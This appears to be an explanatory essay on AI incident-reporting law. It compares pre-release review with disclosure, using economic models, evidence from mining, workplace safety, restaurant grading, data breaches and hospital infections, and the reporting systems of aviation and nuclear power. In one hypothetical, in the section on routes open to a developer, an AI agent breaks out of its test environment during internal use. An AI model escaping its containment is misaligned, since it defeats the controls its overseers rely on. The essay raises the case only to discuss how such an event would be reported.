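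Setting the reporter's penalty at that level leaves deterrence unchanged, because offenders expect to lose the same amount either way. It also saves the cost of investigating people who confess. The same reasoning applies to accidents, such as a chemical leak that a company tried to prevent and then has to report.

The authority still has to investigate people who stay silent, since nobody would confess and accept a penalty if they had no chance of being caught. When offences vary in seriousness, the best policy is to investigate those who report nothing most often, and not to investigate those who confess to the worst offences. AI companies seem to face the opposite incentives, since candid companies attract extra scrutiny, according to Arnold and Llerena.

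An AI developer that reports an incident may face lawsuits and lose customers, in addition to paying any fine. The official penalty for staying silent may be much smaller. California's maximum of $1 million is minor for a large developer, and a one-in-ten chance of paying it has an expected cost of only $100,000. If a report would cost the company one large contract, silence could easily be cheaper, unless the discovery of a cover-up would do even more damage. Lawmakers can encourage reporting by raising the penalty for silence, making detection more likely, or reducing the cost of reporting through legal safe harbours.

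Kaplow and Shavell assume that offenders know what they have done, though they acknowledge exceptions, such as a firm that doesn't know one of its chemicals is a regulated toxic substance. They value reports mainly for the savings on investigation and punishment, and mention only in a footnote that early notice of a toxic spill might limit the damage. If a report can also prevent the next accident, it is worth more than their model allows. A government might sensibly set an even lower penalty for those who report and accept slightly weaker deterrence.

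### The incentive not to look

A company can also avoid having anything to report by not investigating its own product. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) modelled this choice in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. In their model, each firm sells a product whose danger it doesn't know, and can pay for research to find out. Consumers can't see how dangerous the product is or whether the firm has done the research.

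If disclosure is voluntary, firms publish good research results and withhold bad ones. Consumers become only somewhat suspicious of a silent firm, because it may not have done the research at all. Compulsory disclosure prevents firms from hiding bad results this way, which makes research less attractive to them.

For example, suppose a product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. It would earn $100 million if consumers knew it was safe, $16 million if they knew it was dangerous, and $49 million if they knew nobody had done the research to find out. Under compulsory disclosure, a firm that does the research earns $58 million on average, $9 million more than without it. Under voluntary disclosure, suppose suspicion reduces a silent firm's earnings to $41 million. A firm that does the research then earns $100 million if it can report that the product is safe and $41 million if it stays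 silent about a danger. That averages $70.5 million, $29.5 million more than without the research. If the research costs $20 million, the firm will do it only when disclosure is voluntary.

Polinsky and Shavell prove that research is always more valuable to firms under voluntary disclosure than under mandatory disclosure, but that either rule can be better for society. The voluntary rule's advantage is that more firms learn their products are safer than consumers feared, and more people then buy those products. Firms that discover a danger under this rule conceal it and keep selling. This makes the result a weak argument against mandatory disclosure for someone worried about dangerous AI models, who most needs to know about the dangers firms find.

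The incentive not to look still matters, and incident reporting laws create it too. California's deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that never searches its records may never have to report anything. The "reasonable belief" trigger in Illinois only partly solves this, because a developer that hasn't looked has little basis for such a belief.

Strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes however careful it was, would make the two disclosure rules equivalent in the model, because consumers who expect full compensation don't need to know the risk. But this fails when the harm exceeds what the firm can pay. Polinsky and Shavell point out that if the government could perfectly control how much research firms did, compulsory disclosure would clearly be desirable. This is a good argument for combining review with disclosure, because developers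 would then have to test for dangers and share what they find.

Their result depends on the state sometimes being able to discover what a firm knows, for instance through subpoenas and testimony under oath. Their model also assumes that firms can't use their research to make the product safer. An AI developer has an additional reason to look for problems, because it can often fix them before anyone gets hurt.

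In *Regulation and responsible innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026) reach a bleaker result for regulators that act only after a product is on the market. A firm in their model divides limited resources between developing a product and investigating its possible harms, and anything it learns about the harm becomes public. After release, the regulator can investigate the product, fine the firm if there is proof of harm, or try to ban the product even without proof.

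Figueroa and colleagues work out which powers and budget would lead the regulator to make efficient decisions, then show that a firm facing such a regulator wouldn't investigate its product's danger. When the expected harm is modest, the regulator allows products whose danger is unknown, so evidence can only bring the firm a fine. When the expected harm is large, the regulator bans such products. Evidence could save the product from a ban, but the fine would then take all the profit. To give firms a reason to investigate, the government has to accept some inefficient decisions later, for example by limiting fines when the expected harm is large.

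Competition for the market makes each firm investigate less, although total investigation can rise because more firms are doing it. Figueroa and colleagues illustrate this pressure with OpenAI's disbanding of a team that worked on long-term risks. But their model doesn't allow the regulator to investigate before release, so it can't show whether pre-release review would do better. It also concerns products that are hard to modify once a harm is identified. Developers can often retrain an AI model or add safeguards, so the result probably applies less strongly to AI.

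### Combining approval, withdrawal and liability

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) models both checking before release and learning afterwards. A product is either good or bad for society, and at first nobody knows which. Testing it before release costs money and gradually changes the estimated probability that it is good. After release, evidence continues to arrive, perhaps at a different speed. This evidence costs nothing to collect, but a bad product harms people in the meantime.

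The ideal policy has three thresholds. Testing continues until the probability falls low enough to abandon the product or rises high enough to release it. If later evidence lowers the probability to a third threshold between those two, the product is withdrawn. Because withdrawal remains possible, the product can be released without certainty.

Without regulation, the firm in this model would release immediately and never withdraw, since it earns the same from a bad product as from a good one. The government can make it pay damages for as long as a bad product is on sale, order a withdrawal, or require approval before release. Henry and colleagues find that the best combination depends on how much a good product would benefit people other than its seller:

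- If it would bring them no benefit, liability for the full harm is enough.
- If the benefit is small, the government should use all three tools. Approval and withdrawal follow the ideal thresholds, and liability discourages the firm from continuing to test products it should abandon.
- If the benefit is large, the main worry is that the firm will give up on a valuable product too soon. The government should then drop liability and make its standards for both approval and withdrawal more lenient than the ideal.

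They think this roughly matches American practice, which relies mainly on liability for most consumer products and on approval for new drugs. Advanced AI could bring large benefits to people who never pay for it, which on this model would favour lenient approval over liability. But they assume that a bad product does harm at a steady rate. If harm comes in single large events, the damage is done by the time the evidence arrives, and the threat of liability no longer leads the firm to withdraw the product voluntarily, so the government has to order the withdrawal.

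The model's most important assumption for disclosure is that everyone sees the evidence, both before and after release. Henry and colleagues consider this reasonable for medicines, because drug companies must publish trial results and report side effects. AI developers have much weaker duties, so the model assumes the shared access to evidence that an incident-reporting law would have to create. If a regulator expects to learn little after release, the option of withdrawing a bad product is less useful, and the regulator has more reason to require testing beforehand. Good reporting would make it safer to relax the tests.

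Withdrawal also has to be practical. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities, such as company mergers, that reveal useful information only once they start and are then hard to undo. They find that the regulator should sometimes commit in advance not to reconsider its decision. Releasing an open-weight model is an extreme case of such an activity because the developer can't take the model back.

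### A numerical example

None of these papers directly compares pre-release review with incident disclosure. The following illustration does, but its numbers are invented and it does not come from the economic literature.

Suppose a model has a flaw that would cause *N* equally harmful incidents if nobody fixed it. Review catches the flaw before release with probability *d*, so on average (1 − *d*) × *N* incidents remain. Under disclosure, the developer releases the model with its flaw, and each incident leads to a fix with probability *s*, which is the chance that the developer reports the incident multiplied by the chance that the report leads to a fix.

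The first incident always happens. The second happens only if the first didn't lead to a fix, which has probability 1 − *s*. The third happens only if neither of the first two did, which has probability (1 − *s*)². Adding up all *N* terms gives the average number of incidents under disclosure:

(1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*) / *s*

Let the flaw be capable of causing 20 incidents, and let review catch it 60 percent of the time. Review alone then leaves an average of 8 incidents. The results for disclosure depend heavily on *s*:

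| Chance that an incident leads to a fix (*s*) | Incidents left by disclosure alone | Incidents left by both together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.11 | 8.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.04 | 14 | 5.6 |

Disclosure and review are equally good when *s* is about 0.11. Whether disclosure can reach that level depends as much on how often reports lead to repairs as on how often developers report incidents. If half of all reports lead to a repair, developers have to report about 23 percent of incidents for disclosure to match review. If only a tenth of reports lead to a repair, disclosure does worse even when developers report everything. If reviewers caught 90 percent of flaws, however, *s* would have to be about 0.5 for disclosure to match review.

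The figures for pre-release review and incident disclosure combined are based on the assumption that a flaw the reviewers missed is no harder to fix than any other. That is probably optimistic, since whatever hid the flaw from reviewers may also make it hard to diagnose later.

The comparison also depends on *N*, the number of incidents the flaw could cause. If it can cause only one, disclosure prevents nothing, while review reduces the average from 1 to 0.4. With *s* at 0.4, disclosure leads to fewer incidents on average than review once the flaw could cause six. Its advantage then grows with *N*, because the average under disclosure can never exceed 1/*s*, or 2.5, while the average under review keeps rising in proportion to *N*.

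Near misses can change the result for a single disaster. Suppose the developer has to report two near misses before the disaster, and each again has a 0.4 chance of leading to a fix. The chance of the disaster falls to 0.36, slightly lower than with review. If each near miss has only a 0.04 chance of leading to a fix, the chance of the disaster is still 0.92.

The example also assumes that incidents happen one at a time, with time for a repair between them, but many copies of one AI model can fail at once. If the 20 incidents come in four batches of five, and nothing can be fixed during a batch, the average under disclosure rises from 2.5 to about 5.4 when *s* is 0.4. If all 20 happen together, disclosure prevents none of them.

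The example also ignores the losses from delay, although review delays every model, including those without a flaw. It treats all incidents as equally harmful, which overstates the benefit of disclosure if the worst incident might come first. It also leaves out deterrence. A developer that expects to disclose its failures may build a safer model, but it may also look less hard for incidents, which would lower *s*.

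The example also leaves out what companies can learn from each other. Suppose five developers have the same flaw, each facing 20 incidents, and one developer's fix immediately reaches the other four. With *s* at 0.4, disclosure leaves about 2.5 incidents among all five companies, while separate reviews leave 40. But reviewers can share lessons too. If finding the flaw in one model led them to find it in all five, and they had an independent 60 percent chance of spotting it in each model, review would leave about one incident. In practice, a test that misses a flaw in one model will probably miss it in the next, so the real figure would be higher.

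## Studies that measured what happened when disclosure became compulsory

Economic models can explain why a company might become safer when it has to disclose its failures, but not how much safer. Researchers have tried to measure this in other industries, mostly by comparing organisations that a new rule covered with similar ones that it didn't, before and after the rule took effect. If injuries fall by 20 percent in the first group and 8 percent in the second, they attribute the 12-point difference to the rule. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by similar amounts, and most arguments about these studies concern that assumption.

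The best-known studies cover failures that government inspectors had already found, so the disclosure rule only made them more public. Laws on data breaches and hospital infections are closer to AI incident reporting because they require organisations to report on themselves.

### Publicising what inspectors found

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a section of the Dodd-Frank financial reform act that requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. They must also file a notice within four business days if an inspector declares an imminent danger at one of their mines. The federal mine-safety agency already published all of this on its website, so the rule only put public information where investors were more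 likely to see it.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared about 2,700 mines whose owners had to disclose serious safety violations in their financial reports with about 23,500 whose owners did not, from 2002 to 2013. Safety citations per hour of inspection fell by 11 percent in the first group relative to the second, and injuries fell by 13 percent. The injury count covered only deaths, permanent disabilities and injuries that kept a miner off work for at least a week, which are hard to hide. Minor citations, which companies did not have to disclose, also fell, so inspectors probably weren't just downgrading serious violations to spare companies from disclosing them. Coal output per hour worked fell by 7.1 percent, which the study equates to a cost of about 0.9 percent of revenue.

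Investors seem to have been part of the reason. Share prices fell by an average of 0.4 percent in the two days after an imminent-danger notice, and by 2 percent after a company's first one. Before the rule, when such orders appeared only on the agency's website, prices barely moved. Mutual funds also sold shares in the quarters when a company filed a notice, especially funds that advertised socially responsible investing. But the average price falls are only weakly significant, and three-quarters of the companies never filed a notice. Christensen and colleagues also suggest, without testing each explanation separately, that managers may have felt ashamed or paid more attention to safety because they now had to sign off on the figures every quarter.

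The main weakness is that the rule followed a disaster, and disasters make mines safer anyway. Gowrisankaran and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, found that accident rates at mines in the same state fell by 18 to 80 percent in the second year after a disaster. This effect would distort the comparison only if SEC-registered owners reacted more strongly than private ones. Christensen and colleagues checked this against a 2006 safety law that covered every mine and also followed a fatal disaster, and found that the two groups responded to it alike. That is reassuring, but it is only one earlier case.

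A second study found a much larger effect. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about employers whose penalties for violations reached a threshold, which slides by Johnson (2022) give as $40,000. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, so comparing what happened after penalties on either side of the threshold isolates the effect of the publicity. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) found that a press release led other workplaces to comply better and have fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve as much. Duke University, where Johnson works, puts the improvement in compliance at 73 percent.

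OSHA sent the releases to local newspapers, and Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were worried about how their own workers would respond. The American Economic Association points out that weaker unions and struggling local papers could blunt the effect. Part of the effect may also have come from employers learning that they could face large fines, which Johnson lists among the reasons to publicise violations. Because OSHA issued the releases itself, an employer couldn't avoid one by keeping quiet, as an AI developer might avoid disclosure.

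### The dispute over restaurant grades

For years, restaurant grading was the leading example of disclosure that protected people's health. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. Two months later the county began giving each restaurant an A, B or C card after its inspection, and most cities in the county soon made restaurants display the card in the window.

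In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose by about 5 percent after Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurants. Restaurants with an A took in 5 percent more revenue than those with a B, whereas revenue had not responded to hygiene before the cards. Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20 percent compared with the rest of California.

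The result on illness mattered most, because scores can rise without kitchens getting cleaner. Jin and Leslie found a suspicious number of restaurants scoring exactly 90, the lowest score that earned an A, and concluded that inspectors were probably overlooking small violations to help restaurants get the grade. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that someone cited the illness result in 61 percent of the adoption debates it identified.

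Ho and colleagues then showed that the result doesn't hold up. Jin and Leslie's hospital data began in 1995. Older records showed that admissions in Los Angeles had peaked in 1994, during one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history. The main source appears to have been a single large egg ranch. The outbreak hit Southern California but not the north, so a comparison with the whole state credited the grade cards with the end of the outbreak. Neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades, recovered just as well, as the illness reports that Ho and colleagues collected show:

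| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000, Los Angeles | Salmonella cases per 100,000, Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grading begins in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

The original statistical model showed the same "benefit" in the rest of Southern California when run as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998.

The model also had a technical flaw. Jin and Leslie had used admissions for other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, as an extra comparison, since grade cards shouldn't affect them. But they assumed that food-borne and other digestive admissions followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when the two moved in opposite directions. On the model's logarithmic scale, where 0.1 is roughly 10 percent, food-borne admissions fell by 0.19 both in Los Angeles and in the rest of Southern California. Other digestive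 admissions rose by 0.08 in Los Angeles and 0.09 elsewhere. Comparing each type of admission in Los Angeles with the same type elsewhere leaves almost no effect. The original model instead averaged the two trends outside Los Angeles into a single fall of 0.05, which made both the fall in food-borne illness and the rise in other disorders in Los Angeles look unusually large. Together, the two errors produced an apparent benefit of 0.28.

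With both problems fixed, the estimated effect of compulsory grades is zero. But the margin of error runs from about an 18 percent fall in admissions to a 22 percent rise, so a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply with the same title, though they accepted that results from the corrected model were more trustworthy, as Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) noted in their answer, *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*. Admissions in Los Angeles still fell sharply compared with central and northern California, but not compared with the rest of Southern California. Jin and Leslie suggested that grading in Los Angeles might have made restaurants in nearby counties cleaner too. The outbreak explains the data far better than this spillover does. Grades in one county would have had to cut illness equally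 across ten counties within three months, and by Jin and Leslie's own figures, most Los Angeles restaurants did not yet have a card for most of that time. The decline had also started in 1994, more than three years before the first card.

When King County, which includes Seattle, introduced restaurant hygiene grades in 2017, Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias arranged for four areas to receive them in random order. Their paper, *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design* (2020), found that grading had no appreciable effect on illness or hospital admissions. A separate team of inspectors, who observed kitchens for 18 months without grading them, saw no appreciable change in how restaurants handled food. The regular inspectors may have become less willing to cite serious violations. With only four areas, the trial could have missed a small benefit. The public also seemed to report more suspected food poisoning,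 which could help officials find outbreaks.

*Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections* (Firestone and Hedberg, 2018) found that after New York City introduced letter grades in 2010, salmonella infections fell by 5.3 percent a year relative to the rest of the state. But the city changed its inspection schedule, fines and training at the same time. Infections also fell by 7.5 percent a year in the surrounding counties, almost as fast as the 8.8 percent in the city. Firestone and Hedberg think commuters may have benefited from cleaner restaurants in the city, but a cause common to the whole region would produce the same pattern.

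*Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when the review site Yelp displayed San Francisco's hygiene inspection scores, purchase intentions fell by 12 percent for low-scoring restaurants relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants cut purchase intentions by a further 9 percent and made those restaurants less likely to receive a second warning. So disclosure can change customers' behavior and even restaurants' scores, but there is no clear evidence that fewer people get sick. Similarly, AI developers could learn to avoid whatever counts as a reportable incident without making their models safer.

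### Organisations that must report on themselves

States adopted their data-breach notification laws in different years, so researchers could compare states that had one with states that didn't yet. In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) made this comparison using identity-theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, and found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent on average. An earlier version of the paper, with data up to 2007, found a reduction of only 2 percent, according to Schneier in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*.

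Several things could hide a larger effect. Company breaches cause at most 35 percent of known identity thefts, so even a perfect law would not prevent most of them. A national company that improves its security because of California's law also protects its customers in states without one, which shrinks the difference between states. And people who receive a breach notice may be more likely to notice and report identity theft.

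It is also unclear whether companies became any more careful. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) notes that fear of lawsuits and of damage to their reputation might lead them to take more care. It adds that customers who know about a breach can protect themselves, for example by cancelling a card. That alone could reduce identity theft even if the company's security did not improve. That reduction would still be a benefit, and it is a good reason to notify the victims of an AI incident.

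More than a decade after the first estimates, *Sound and Fury* describes the effectiveness of data breach notification laws as "far from settled". Part of the difficulty is that the laws differ so much. Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* describes later research by Aniket Kesari, who objects to treating them as one policy. Some require companies to tell a regulator as well as consumers. They also differ in who can enforce them and in how likely harm must be before a company has to give notice. It is therefore hard to judge any particular design from an average across all of them.

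Many states also make hospitals report infections that patients catch during treatment. *Impact of State Reporting Laws on Central Line–Associated Bloodstream Infection Rates in U.S. Adult Intensive Care Units* (Liu, Herzig and colleagues, 2017) examined infections from central lines, the tubes that doctors place in large veins. It used data from 2006 to 2012 and found that, after allowing for the general downward trend, infection rates were about a third lower in states with reporting laws. The difference first appeared roughly six months before a law took effect.

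Hospitals may have been preparing for the law, and Liu and colleagues think changes in the use of central lines or more resources for infection control probably explain the result. Intensive-care patients can rarely choose their hospital, so any effect of the law more likely came from hospitals paying closer attention than from patients going elsewhere. But because the improvement started before the law, hospitals in those states may already have been getting better for other reasons. And hospitals count their own infections, so some of the fall could come from stricter rules about what to count.

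The hospital study is therefore the most encouraging for AI incident reporting, but also one of the easiest to doubt. The studies of mines and workplaces are more convincing, but disclosure there depended on inspectors finding the problems first.

### Routes open to an AI developer

Suppose an AI agent breaks out of its test environment during internal use, and its developer fixes the flaw before anyone outside the company is harmed. If the event met the threshold in California's law, the developer would send a confidential report to a state agency and would not face most of the pressures described in these studies.

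Customers wouldn't find out which developer to avoid, because even the agency's annual summary is anonymised. If the developer had to publish the report under its own name, companies running agents built on the same model would have good reason to pay attention, but other customers might not care about a failure in testing that never affected the product they use.

Investors would have the same problem. The mine-safety rule applied to every serious citation, however small its financial effect, but a contained failure in a test would rarely be material enough to trigger the federal rule on cybersecurity incidents. A privately held developer has no share price to worry about, and a single AI incident might be too small to affect the share price of a company like Google. Christensen and colleagues found that share prices generally reacted more strongly when a company's main business was mining.

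Employees could matter more, because leading AI researchers are hard to replace and a developer with a reputation for carelessness might struggle to recruit them. But the comparison with Johnson's study is imperfect. Workers could learn about dangers to themselves from OSHA's press releases, while staff at an AI developer may already know about an internal incident, and most of the danger may fall on other people.

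Publicity can also change how other companies behave. Johnson's result is about workplaces that were not in the press release, and similarly, OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own records. This may be the best argument for publishing incidents from internal use, because rival developers run similar tests and may have the same weaknesses. A regulator could pass on the lesson without naming the company, as confidential reporting systems in aviation do, but companies would then have less reason to worry about their reputations.

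If reports are fully confidential, they can improve safety only by making the developer itself pay attention to the incident. Someone has to decide whether the event qualifies, write it up and probably explain it to a senior manager. But a short statement to a state agency might not require much thought. Lawmakers could require more by making an executive certify a record of all incidents every quarter, as the mining companies had to do. None of these studies measured the effect of attention separately from the other ways disclosure can improve safety, so the case for relying on it is fairly weak.

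### Where the comparisons stop

None of these studies compares disclosure with any form of pre-release review. In several of them, government inspection continued throughout. Federal inspectors must visit surface mines at least twice a year and underground mines at least four times, whoever owns them. The 13 percent fall in mining injuries is therefore the effect of adding publicity to regular inspection. It can't show what disclosure would do without inspection, and frontier AI developers mostly have no routine government inspections.

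A similar study of AI laws would be very hard. There are only a few frontier developers, and California's law covers all the large ones that operate there, which leaves no good comparison group. There may also be too few incidents. If incidents are independent and a law cuts them by 20 percent, researchers would need about 170 incidents before the law and 140 after it for the drop to be statistically significant by the usual standard. A drop from ten to eight could easily be chance. Researchers would also need to count incidents using a source other than developers' reports, because the law itself would affect those reports.

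Researchers need frequent events to measure an effect, so these studies concern citations, injuries, infections and stolen identities. They don't show whether disclosure also prevents rare disasters. Safer habits might prevent both everyday injuries and disasters, but a company could also reduce its everyday injuries while neglecting the risk of an unlikely explosion. The mine-safety rule was a response to the Upper Big Branch disaster, but Gowrisankaran and colleagues counted only five mining disasters in the United States between 2000 and 2014, far too few to tell whether the rule has made another one like it less likely.

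## How incident reporting has worked in aviation, nuclear power, medicine and cars

Governments also rely on incident reporting in industries where rare disasters are a risk. Aviation and nuclear power have collected reports of small failures for about half a century in the hope of preventing large ones. Medicine collects them too, but its record shows that many incidents can go unreported even when the law requires reporting. Automated cars are the closest parallel to frontier AI, because they run on software that a few companies keep changing, and American federal law generally doesn't require approval before they go on the road.

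### From a pilot's report to a repair

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too soon. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

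The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by funding a national collection of such reports, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The FAA asked NASA to run the system, since pilots might not report their mistakes to the agency that can suspend their licences. ASRS opened in April 1976 and takes reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and anyone else who sees a problem.

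According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days, and one of them may telephone the reporter. NASA removes anything that could identify the people involved, returns the part of the form with the reporter's name on it as a receipt, and destroys the original. If the report describes a continuing hazard, the analysts send an anonymised alert to whoever can fix it. A 2023 alert concerned confusing markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the area met official standards, but that it would enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots wouldn't mistake closed pavement for a taxiway. Another alert led the FAA to discover that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern.

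NASA can't order anyone to make these repairs. Alerts are also uncommon, at about one for every 280 reports (8,150 from 2.3 million). The other reports are useful mainly when taken together. NASA says they contributed to the "sterile cockpit" rule of 1981, which bars crews from non-essential activities during critical phases of flight, and to the development of collision-avoidance equipment. But it acknowledges that the number of accidents prevented is "unknowable".

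People who report get limited protection from punishment. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that the agency may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years;
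- the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

This is better for the pilot than Kaplow and Shavell's model of self-reporting, in which people who confess receive a reduced penalty. The FAA doesn't see the pilot's report, so reporting doesn't make punishment more likely. If the agency learns of the violation some other way, the pilot can show the receipt. The main exceptions are reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA passes on with names attached.

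*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) describes NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as the gold standard for voluntary reporting. The number of reports is a poor measure of how safe flying is, because nobody knows how many mistakes pilots don't report. Monthly reports have risen from about 400 in the early days to more than 10,000, which could reflect more flights, easier forms or greater trust in NASA.

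A study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that 91 percent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reached the FAA's database, although reporting them is mainly voluntary. Bird strikes often leave visible evidence and are rarely anyone's fault. Airlines, airports and controllers can all report the same strike. Most reports came through one channel, but at least ten others contributed.

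### Compulsory reports and independent investigators

Aviation has both compulsory and voluntary reporting. American operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, of accidents and certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls. European law gives pilots, engineers and other staff 72 hours to report listed events to their employer, which then has 72 hours to tell the authorities. If the employer identifies a safety risk, it must send preliminary findings within 30 days and should normally complete its analysis within three months. New York and Illinois have set the same 72-hour deadline for AI developers but do not require preliminary findings or a later analysis.

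After an accident, the NTSB tries to establish the cause. It doesn't regulate airlines or approve aircraft, so it can criticise the FAA's decisions without having to defend its own. Manufacturers and airlines supply experts to its investigations, and Wei and Heim note that access to information about the accident gives these companies an incentive to take part. Federal law keeps the board's conclusions about the probable cause out of lawsuits for damages.

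The NTSB can only recommend changes. The Department of Transportation must reply within 90 days, but the FAA can refuse to act. Investigations also take time, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, were less than five months apart. Airliners at least carry recorders that preserve evidence of what went wrong, whereas California's frontier AI law requires developers to submit a short statement about an incident, which is much less than an investigator would need.

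### Nuclear plants

The American nuclear industry also missed a warning. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at only 9 percent power, and the operators recovered in time. An engineer at the reactor's designer urged the company to warn other plants, but no clear warning reached them. In March 1979 a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Operators there made the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

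Plants now have to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) of significant events within one, four or eight hours, depending on the type. A written report, which the NRC publishes, usually follows within 60 days. It must explain the cause and what the plant is doing to prevent a repeat.

The NRC also calculates how likely an event was to lead to reactor core damage, given the equipment that had failed or was out of service. It classifies the event as a "precursor" if the probability was at least one in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it was at least one in a thousand. This lets regulators tell a serious near miss from a trivial one. But it depends on detailed models of how a plant can fail, and nobody has comparable models for frontier AI.

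Plants also share lessons through a private body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which electricity companies founded in 1979 after Three Mile Island. INPO collects reports of problems, sends recommendations to every plant, and inspects each plant about every two years with teams that include staff from other companies. The results are confidential, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and a poor rating can raise a plant's insurance costs. Unlike NASA, INPO can therefore check whether anyone acted on a warning.

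Davis-Besse had a licence, federal inspectors on site, a duty to report and regular visits from INPO, but it still had another serious failure. In 2002, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole more than six inches deep in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining was holding back the pressurised water, and the plant had come close to a major accident. A few months earlier, the plant's operator had persuaded the NRC to let it postpone an inspection, partly by giving a misleading account of previous ones. The company later agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution.

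### Which near misses airlines learn from

A near miss can be reassuring because nothing bad happened. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) tested whether airlines treat near misses as warnings. They used data on American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and compared each airline with itself over time, so that lasting differences between airlines wouldn't distort the result. The sample included 64 airlines, according to *Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says* (2016).

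Airlines became safer after their own accidents, after other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses without a clear warning of serious danger. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* explains that airlines learned from a near miss only if it belonged to a recognised category already known to have caused accidents.

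Airlines learned mainly from near misses that resembled past disasters, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that near misses will reveal new kinds of danger. In The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), Madsen says that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry. AI developers may find it even harder to learn from near misses, because they have no long history of accidents to help them judge which ones matter.

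Every airline in the study already had access to a reporting system, so the study doesn't measure the effect of having one. It shows that information alone isn't enough, because someone has to recognise that an event was dangerous even though it caused no harm, and repeated success makes that harder. In March 2000, Southwest Flight 1455 ran off the end of a runway at Burbank, California, broke through a metal barrier and stopped near a petrol station. Its pilots had flown a steep, fast approach that had worked before, and the extra risk had come to seem normal.

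Even a careful count of near misses can be ambiguous. Madsen and colleagues cite a month of surveillance data from four airports, which recorded how often aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision:

| Airport | Near-collisions | Aircraft interactions | Near-collisions per 100,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York JFK | 8 | 148,883 | 5.4 |
| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8.3 |
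| Minneapolis–St Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9.3 |
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30.4 |

Atlanta had the most near-collisions, while Memphis had the fewest but by far the highest rate. With only five events, that high rate could be partly chance. A high rate could also mean that an airport is dangerous, or that its controllers are good at handling aircraft close together. No collisions occurred that month, so the data couldn't show which.

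### Sharing the credit with licensing

Flying and nuclear power are much safer than they were in the 1970s, but incident reporting isn't the only reason. The FAA approves aircraft designs and licenses airlines, pilots and mechanics. The NRC licenses reactors and the people who operate them, and stations its own inspectors at every working plant. Technology and training have also improved. After the TWA crash, for example, the FAA supported a reporting system and also required airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground. It is hard to separate the effects of the reporting system and the warning equipment using accident statistics.

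Reporting in these industries also depends on licensing. The FAA's promise not to suspend a pilot's licence matters only because pilots need one to fly. When ASRS reports reveal a dangerous practice, the FAA can change the rules for every airline at once. NRC analysts can estimate how close a plant came to disaster partly because its owner had to document the design to get a licence.

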